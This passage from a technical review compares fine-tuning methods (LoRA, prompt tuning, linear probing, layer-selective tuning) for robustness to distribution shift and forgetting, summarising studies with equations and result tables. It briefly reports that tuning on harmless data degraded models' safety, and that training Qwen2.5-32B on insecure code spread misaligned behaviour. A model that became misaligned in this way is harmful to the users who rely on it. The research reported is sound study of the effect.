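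The nearest direct comparison of tuning methods used harmless training data. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) trained 235 versions of four chat models on ordinary conversations. They used LoRA, prompt tuning, its variant P-tuning, and IA³, which trains vectors that scale some of the model's internal values. The two soft-prompt methods reduced safety more often than LoRA and IA³ did, although they left every original weight frozen. The pretrained model also made a large difference. Safety declined most steeply in Gemma and stayed comparatively stable in Llama.

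## Why freezing weights might help, and why it might not

Freezing weights improved OOD performance in some experiments but left it unchanged or reduced it in others. A good explanation of the benefit should therefore also predict when freezing will not help.

### How a new output layer can distort features

Developers often add an output layer with random weights to a pretrained model. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue that this can make full fine-tuning damage the features the model learned in pretraining. They compare full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only the new output layer.

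Their analysis uses a model with two layers and no nonlinearity. A pretrained matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features $Bx$, and the output layer $v$ combines these into a prediction:

$$f(x)=v^TBx$$

For a training example with the correct answer $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B=2\,(v^TBx-y)\,v\,x^T$$

If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $x^Tu=0$ and multiplying the gradient by $u$ gives zero, so training never changes the features $Bu$. Full fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like the training data but not those of inputs in new directions. The same output layer then has to work for both kinds of features.

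For example, suppose the correct answer is $20x_1+20x_2$ and the model has a single pretrained feature, $B=(3,3)$. This feature is perfect, because multiplying it by 20/3 always gives the correct answer. The only training input is $(1,0)$, with the answer 20. Linear probing learns $v=20/3$, so the model also gives the correct answer, 20, for the unfamiliar input $(0,1)$.

Full fine-tuning starts with $v=0$ and changes $v$ and the first entry of $B$ together. If the training steps are very small, the square of that entry minus the square of $v$ stays at 9. Training ends when the product of the entry and $v$ reaches 20, with the entry at 5 and $v$ at 4. The second entry of $B$ is still 3, so the model gives $4\times3=12$ for the input $(0,1)$. The model fits the training data perfectly, and more ID testing would not reveal the problem.

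Stopping early doesn't help in this example, since the prediction for $(0,1)$ rises from 0 to 12 during training and never reaches 20. Kumar and colleagues prove this more generally. With perfect pretrained features, linear probing has no OOD error, while full fine-tuning from a random output layer has some throughout training. Full fine-tuning does better on ID data when the features are imperfect, because it can correct them.

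### Training the output layer first

The remedy is to train only the output layer first and then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, the first stage sets $v$ to 20/3, which reduces the error to zero, so the second stage leaves the features unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on image models with ten distribution shifts. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
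| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The two-stage method did best on OOD data even though it eventually trained every weight, so the pretrained weights can be protected without freezing them throughout training.

Other results fit the explanation. Choosing the learning rate and stopping point by OOD accuracy raised full fine-tuning to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. On a dataset of animal photos, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The two-stage method moved both about a twentieth as far. But the difference between ID and OOD images under full fine-tuning was small, whereas in the linear model some features don't move at all. Real images from different sources probably share many directions, which would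 make the contrast smaller than in the linear model.

If this explanation is right, full fine-tuning should do better than linear probing when the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small, and it did. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the OOD animal photos and linear probing scored 66%. On CIFAR-10.1, a new test set made to closely resemble CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing scored 82.7%.

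### When there is no new output layer

T5 and GPT-2 generate answers with the output layer from pretraining. In the theory, the damage depends on how far the initial output layer is from the ideal one, so a good starting layer should reduce it. If $v$ starts at 4 instead of 0 in the example above, full fine-tuning predicts 14.6 for the unfamiliar input instead of 12. Kumar and colleagues suggest starting CLIP from its zero-shot classifier for this reason.

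Some evidence from language models supports this. In the survey of question-answering models, prompt-based fine-tuning on a few examples, which keeps the pretrained output layer, produced more robust models than fine-tuning with a new output layer. This advantage shrank as the number of training examples grew.

However, a random output layer can't be the only cause of poor OOD performance. Full fine-tuning did much worse than prefix tuning on new WebNLG topics with a medium-sized GPT-2, and much worse than prompt tuning on TextbookQA with T5, although neither model needed a new output layer. Mai and colleagues initialized CLIP's output layer from the class names, and full fine-tuning still did much worse than PEFT on shifted images. Full fine-tuning could still have distorted the features in these cases, since any large training error can change them, but the theory doesn't predict by how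 much.

It is also unclear how far the explanation favours PEFT. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a workshop talk on the same ideas, extends the argument to tuning only prefixes or embedding layers, on the grounds that this preserves pretrained information. But adapters and LoRA also change a model's features, and if they sit below a randomly initialised output layer, they receive the same misleading error signal early in training.

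LoRA can even change features in directions that full fine-tuning leaves alone. In the linear model, the first LoRA step changes the features of a perpendicular input $u$ in proportion to

$$(Ax)\cdot(Au)$$

where $A$ is LoRA's random starting matrix. This product is zero on average over all possible starting matrices, but usually not for any particular one. The claim that training leaves new directions untouched therefore doesn't carry over to LoRA.

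### Learning less and forgetting less

A simpler explanation is that PEFT preserves a model's abilities because it teaches the model less. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this by training Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a much smaller set of questions and answers. They measured learning with programming problems (HumanEval) or grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), and forgetting with the average score on three tests of commonsense reasoning and science.

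They tried many learning rates for each method and applied LoRA to all the attention and feed-forward matrices. The LoRA results in the table are from rank 256, except the general score for code questions, which is from rank 64. The general scores don't always come from the same point in training as the best task scores.

| Training data | Best task score, full | Best task score, LoRA | General score, full | General score, LoRA |
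|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, questions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning from raw text on both code and mathematics. It also forgot much less after training on code, but only slightly less after training on mathematics. Lower ranks generally reduced both learning and forgetting, so developers can use the rank to balance the two.

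For code, LoRA didn't forget less only because it learned less. After training on code questions, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. For mathematics questions, full fine-tuning gave a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. With raw mathematical text, the two methods forgot similar amounts at the same GSM8K score, but full fine-tuning then reached higher scores without forgetting more.

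LoRA also prevented more forgetting than weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, or dropout, which randomly switches off part of the attention computation during training. Models trained with either of these standard methods for limiting overfitting forgot about as much as models trained with ordinary full fine-tuning.

Later results are mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* by Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) reports that the smaller RoBERTa model forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on six classification tasks, although both methods reached equivalent accuracy. In one experiment in *Least but not Last* (2026), the two methods had almost the same task accuracy, but LoRA forgot slightly more, with a forgetting score of 6.62 against 5.30 for full fine-tuning. In another, LoRA was more accurate and forgot less (0.43 against 2.69).

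Models fine-tuned with LoRA can also forget a lot in absolute terms. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA substantially lowered performance on the model's original abilities. Penalising movement away from the original model reduced this drop by about 4 percentage points, but strong penalties reduced or slowed learning.

These studies measure retained general ability, which is not the same as robustness to distribution shift. A question-answering model could keep all its common sense and still rely on a shortcut it learned from SQuAD. LoRA also doesn't keep every kind of behaviour closer to the original. When Qwen2.5-32B was trained on insecure code, misaligned behaviour spread further with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

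### New singular directions

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting inside the weight matrices. Their method relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^T$$

The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ are called singular vectors, and each has length 1. For an input $x$, part $i$ takes the dot product of $x$ with $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds that amount of $u_i$ to the output. For example, if $\sigma_1=5$ and the input is $v_1$, the output is $5u_1$. The parts with the largest singular values have the strongest effects.

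They compared the strongest singular vectors after fine-tuning with all the pretrained ones. After full fine-tuning, almost every strong vector closely resembled a pretrained one. LoRA also produced strong vectors that resembled none of them, meaning that their cosine similarity with every pretrained singular vector was below a chosen threshold. The researchers named these vectors intruder dimensions. A mixture of many pretrained vectors can meet this condition. An equal mixture of 100, for instance, has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each.

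A likely reason is that LoRA has to fit its whole update into a few directions, so it may change each one a lot. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on code produced updates with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical LoRA updates. Consistent with this, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in Llama-2-7B at LoRA ranks up to 256, but not at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics.

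### Do the new directions cause forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates. They measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting words in a sample of its pretraining text. The number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means they always rose together. In Llama-2-7B the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders had no clear relationship with task accuracy in either model.

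At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing the scaling constant $\alpha$ at 8 for every rank gave about the same task performance as setting it to twice the rank, but caused more intruders and more forgetting.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers changed their strength after training. They took the strongest intruder in each weight matrix and replaced the fine-tuned matrix $W$ with

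$$W+(\lambda-1)\,\sigma_iu_iv_i^T$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ leaves the intruder unchanged, and $\lambda=0$ removes it. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics questions, $\lambda=0.3$ undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model trained to detect duplicate questions, $\lambda=0.7$ also undid a third of the forgetting, with no loss of accuracy. Weakening pretrained singular vectors of similar strength instead increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruders cause part of the forgetting in LoRA models.

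Intruder dimensions don't explain why full fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting than LoRA. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, yet they forgot more after training on one task, so something else must damage their general abilities.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated. LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but here performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA, especially at low ranks. Keeping a separate LoRA update for each task avoids this problem.

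LoRA's starting directions may also matter. In one experiment, *Least but not Last* compared LoRA initialized from different singular directions of the pretrained weights. Starting from the strongest directions gave a forgetting score of 4.55, while starting from those in the middle gave scores as low as 2.09. Task accuracy was between 93% and 94% in both cases.

### Where the change is made

Tuning only GPT-2's top two layers gave worse results on new topics than full fine-tuning. This suggests that the effect of freezing depends on which weights stay frozen, not just how many. The right weights to freeze may depend on the shift.

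In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this with image models. They trained each model on one dataset, then tuned selected layers on a small number of labelled examples from the shifted data. For corrupted images, tuning only the first block of layers scored 82.8%, compared with 79.9% for tuning all layers. When they swapped the class labels but left the images unchanged, tuning only the last layer scored 93.8%, compared with 85.9% for tuning all layers.

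A two-layer network shows why. Suppose the shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix $M$. Replacing the first layer $B$ with $BM^{-1}$ undoes the shift, because

$$BM^{-1}(Mx)=Bx$$

The rest of the network can stay the same. If the inputs don't change but every correct answer doubles, doubling the last layer's parameters is enough. Tuning all the layers could also solve either problem, but with few examples it may change layers that were already correct.

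They found a similar pattern with CLIP on two natural shifts. The Camelyon17 tissue images vary in lighting and preparation between hospitals, and the FMoW satellite images vary in the shapes and spacing of buildings between regions.

| Part of CLIP tuned | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Everything | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Input embedding only | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
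| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer only | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Tuning the input embedding worked best for the tissue images and added almost nothing for the satellite images. Tuning the last three blocks showed the opposite pattern.

These models were trained on labelled examples of the shifted data, so the results measure how well a model adapts to a known shift. They don't show which layers to freeze when the shift is unknown. They do suggest that no single choice will be best for every shift, which may help explain why comparisons on different datasets disagree. The benefit depended on having little data, because the gap on corrupted images narrowed when the researchers added more examples.

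### The size and rank of the change

Weight averaging improved CLIP's robustness by shrinking the change from fine-tuning, which suggests that large changes are harmful. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model of attention, in which forgetting begins when a LoRA update passes a certain size. The model also has a second threshold, in the number of layers.

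But size alone doesn't predict which method will be most robust. *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri–Rao Product* by Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduces KRAdapter, which changes weight matrices in many directions using about as many parameters as LoRA at rank 16 to 32. It builds each column of the update by multiplying every number in one short list by every number in another, so the lists $(1,2)$ and $(3,5)$ give the column $(3,5,6,10)$. Two lists of 32 numbers are enough to build a column of 1,024.

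They adapted three sizes of CLIP to ImageNet and tested them on shifted datasets. They then divided the average accuracy gain on the shifted datasets by the gain on ImageNet, with both gains measured against the zero-shot model. With the smallest model, full fine-tuning gained 12.9 points on ImageNet and 3.4 on the shifted datasets, a ratio of 0.26. The last column gives the average Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the updates to the attention layers.

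| CLIP model | Method | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Gain ratio | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LoRA | 72.9% | 58.2% | 0.27 | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | KRAdapter | 72.5% | 59.9% | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | Full fine-tuning | 75.5% | 58.9% | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | LoRA | 83.3% | 77.2% | 0.39 | 6.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | KRAdapter | 83.6% | 78.2% | 0.49 | 2.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 76.7% | 0.27 | 1.0 |
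| ViT-H/14 | LoRA | 83.7% | 75.9% | 0.04 | 7.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | KRAdapter | 84.7% | 78.8% | 0.48 | 5.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | Full fine-tuning | 85.5% | 78.6% | 0.39 | 1.9 |

Full fine-tuning made the smallest changes at every model size, but KRAdapter always had a higher gain ratio and higher OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning. LoRA froze every pretrained weight but changed the attention matrices four to seven times as much as full fine-tuning did. It also had lower OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning on two of the three models.

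Albert and colleagues attribute KRAdapter's robustness to its high effective rank, which means it spreads the change over many directions. Their language-model results only partly support this. They trained models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on questions with two possible answers. With Llama 3.1, KRAdapter scored 64.7% on these OOD tests and LoRA scored 55.6%. With Qwen2.5, KRAdapter scored 70.8% and LoRA 59.8%, but DoRA, a low-rank method, scored 70.6%. SinLoRA, which produces full-rank updates, scored only 57.1%.

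The change of answer format also complicates these results. On BoolQ, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, LoRA scored 42% with Llama 3.1, which is worse than guessing. Some of the difference between methods may therefore come from whether the model still follows the required format. The language experiments also had no full fine-tuning baseline, so they can't show whether freezing weights helped.

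### Limiting the size of LoRA updates

Several researchers have tried to make LoRA more robust by limiting how far it moves the weights. *LARGO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate limit for each LoRA matrix during training. It reports better OOD accuracy than existing PEFT methods on image datasets.

A study from May 2026 applied a related idea to altered prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, start from the observation that a LoRA update can amplify small changes in the input. If an edit changes a token's vector from $h$ to $h+\varepsilon$, then the output of an adapted weight matrix changes by

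$$W_0\varepsilon+BA\varepsilon$$

The first term comes from the frozen weights, and the second can grow with the LoRA update. They therefore penalize the Frobenius norm of $B$ times that of $A$, summed over the query and key matrices, in the training loss. A second penalty discourages differences in meaning between the summary of the original text and the summary of an edited version, with extra weight on the parts that change most.

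They compared the new method with two earlier robustness methods, SMART and R3F, on summarisation. The edits included typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases. Their combined risk score mostly measures how much a summary's meaning changes after an edit, so lower is better. When BART was trained on CNN/Daily Mail news and tested on biomedical articles, the new method scored 0.19, SMART 0.33 and R3F 0.58. When it was trained on XSum and tested on CNN/Daily Mail, the scores were 0.27, 0.34 and 0.63.

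Smaller updates don't seem to be enough to explain these gains. On biomedical summaries with the 7-billion-weight Mistral model, the new method and SMART both had a risk of 0.44, even though a measure based on the size of the LoRA update was 58 for the new method and 462 for SMART. With BART trained and tested on CNN/Daily Mail, the new method again had the smaller update but a slightly higher risk than SMART, 0.20 against 0.18.

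Li and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that controlling the norm explains robustness. They always used the norm penalty together with the penalty on changes in meaning, and left testing each one separately to future work. Every method in the comparison also used LoRA, so we can't tell from the experiment whether limiting the update makes LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning.
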